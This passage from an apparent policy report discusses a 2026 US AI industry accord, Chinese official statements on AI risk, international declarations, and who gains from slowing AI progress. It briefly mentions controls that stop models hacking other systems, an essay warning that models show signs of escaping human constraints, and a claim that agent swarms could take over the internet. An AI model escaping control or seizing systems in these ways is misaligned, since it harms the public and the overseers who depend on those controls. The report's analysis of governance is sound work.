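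- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

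The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The accord says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense.

Trump's AI "constitution" creates no legal duties. He called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei calls it only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's adviser, says the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

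The accord does almost nothing to limit the pace of AI progress. A company has to monitor its model's capabilities, but no result obliges it to stop or wait. The outside auditor checks whether the controls work, not how fast the company is advancing, and a company faces no penalty for ignoring the auditor. The accord is therefore weaker on pacing than Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, which specified when Anthropic would have to stop.

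The accord does extend one part of Amodei's plan. In November he noted that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and Google, Meta and xAI had all signed. However, an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the accord as Mascellino describes it, whereas embedded evaluators would be there all year. The regular meetings could also give the companies a place to discuss pace, but a president's signature doesn't change antitrust law, so they could still face lawsuits if they agreed there to delay their models.

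### What Chinese officials say

China's government has said for years that people must remain in control of AI, and the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, includes that principle. In the same document, China opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to American export controls. China, like Amodei, expresses concern for safety, but it opposes the chip export controls that he supports.

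Chinese leaders also acknowledge that they are behind. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China had to face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts, according to the state news agency Xinhua. He singled out high-end chips and basic software. A government trying to catch up is unlikely to welcome a freeze that leaves it in second place.

Official language about the dangers has become stronger since then. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. If the standards cover training as well as release, they could let Chinese regulators hold back a dangerous model before anyone uses it. But the announcement was only a plan, and a safety standard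 slows a developer only if its models would otherwise fail it.

The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

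The essay is evidence that Americans aren't alone in worrying about losing control of AI. It describes much the same danger that Amodei's compulsory wait is meant to prevent. But an essay in a party journal doesn't commit the government to anything. A government that fears an intelligence explosion might seek an agreement to prevent one, or it might decide that it can't let America have one first.

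Xi was milder when he spoke to Trump, proposing that the two countries continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The public record from the summit therefore supports cooperation against criminals and terrorists, and Amodei would also begin there. Amodei told CBS that "even the Chinese don't want that", referring to bioterrorism. Shultz took offence at the "even", with some reason. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) described Xi as more measured about AI than Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

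In late 2026, Chinese official publications treated the danger as more serious than the American president did. The main obstacle to a deal may have been in Washington. But nobody had tested that by making China an offer, and China has always found it easy to support human control of AI in general terms.

### Other countries

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the first international statement about frontier AI, the Bletchley Declaration, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Amodei presented Anthropic's scaling policy at the same summit. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to identify shared risks, support research on them and develop their own policies, which could differ by country. The declaration wasn't binding and didn't mention limiting the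 pace of AI, but the United States and China did not both sign any later statement about catastrophic risk covered in this report.

That consensus was hard to keep. At the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, China signed a broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

France tried again on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

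The Paris Call would be difficult to violate, because the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when to allow a test. Its alerts could be more useful, since they would reach countries that the American-Chinese channel leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted outside evaluators, so they gave up little by signing.

Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His appeal is not binding, and a year is a short time to negotiate a treaty. But the danger could come within that year if Amodei is right that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. The United States and China can each veto action by the Security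 Council, so a framework that either opposed would have to rely on persuasion.

Some countries without frontier AI companies have more influence than these statements suggest, because they supply the hardware. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three main makers of AI memory are South Korean. If their governments acted together, they could slow AI everywhere by restricting production. They are unlikely to try this against American wishes, because they would lose a lot of money and because Taiwan and South Korea depend on America for their security. But they could insist on a say in any agreement that relied on tracking chips from the factory.

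### Who gains from a slower pace

How much a country gains from an AI slowdown depends heavily on whether its rival slows down too. If only the United States slows, China gets safer American models and a chance to catch up. If both slow equally, China still gets the safer models but may lose the chance to catch up. This gives China a reason to encourage American restraint without promising its own, and the United States a reason to make its restraint conditional on China's.

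Countries without frontier AI companies have the simplest reason to want a slowdown, because they bear the risks of accidents in models they don't control and have no lead to lose. But a slowdown would also make them wait longer for better medicines and cheaper services, which would hurt poor countries in particular.

| | Gains from a slower pace | Losses from a slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader (the United States)** | Time to make its own models safe; if China slows equally, it keeps its lead | Later profits and medical advances; its lead, if it slows alone |
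| **The follower (China)** | Less danger from American models; time to build better chips; a chance to catch up if only America slows | Later economic benefits; under a joint limit, its best chance of overtaking America, and some secrecy if it admits inspectors |
| **States without frontier companies** | Less danger from models they don't control; time to pass laws and strengthen their defences | Later access to better medicines and services; fewer orders for those that supply chips or chip-making machines |
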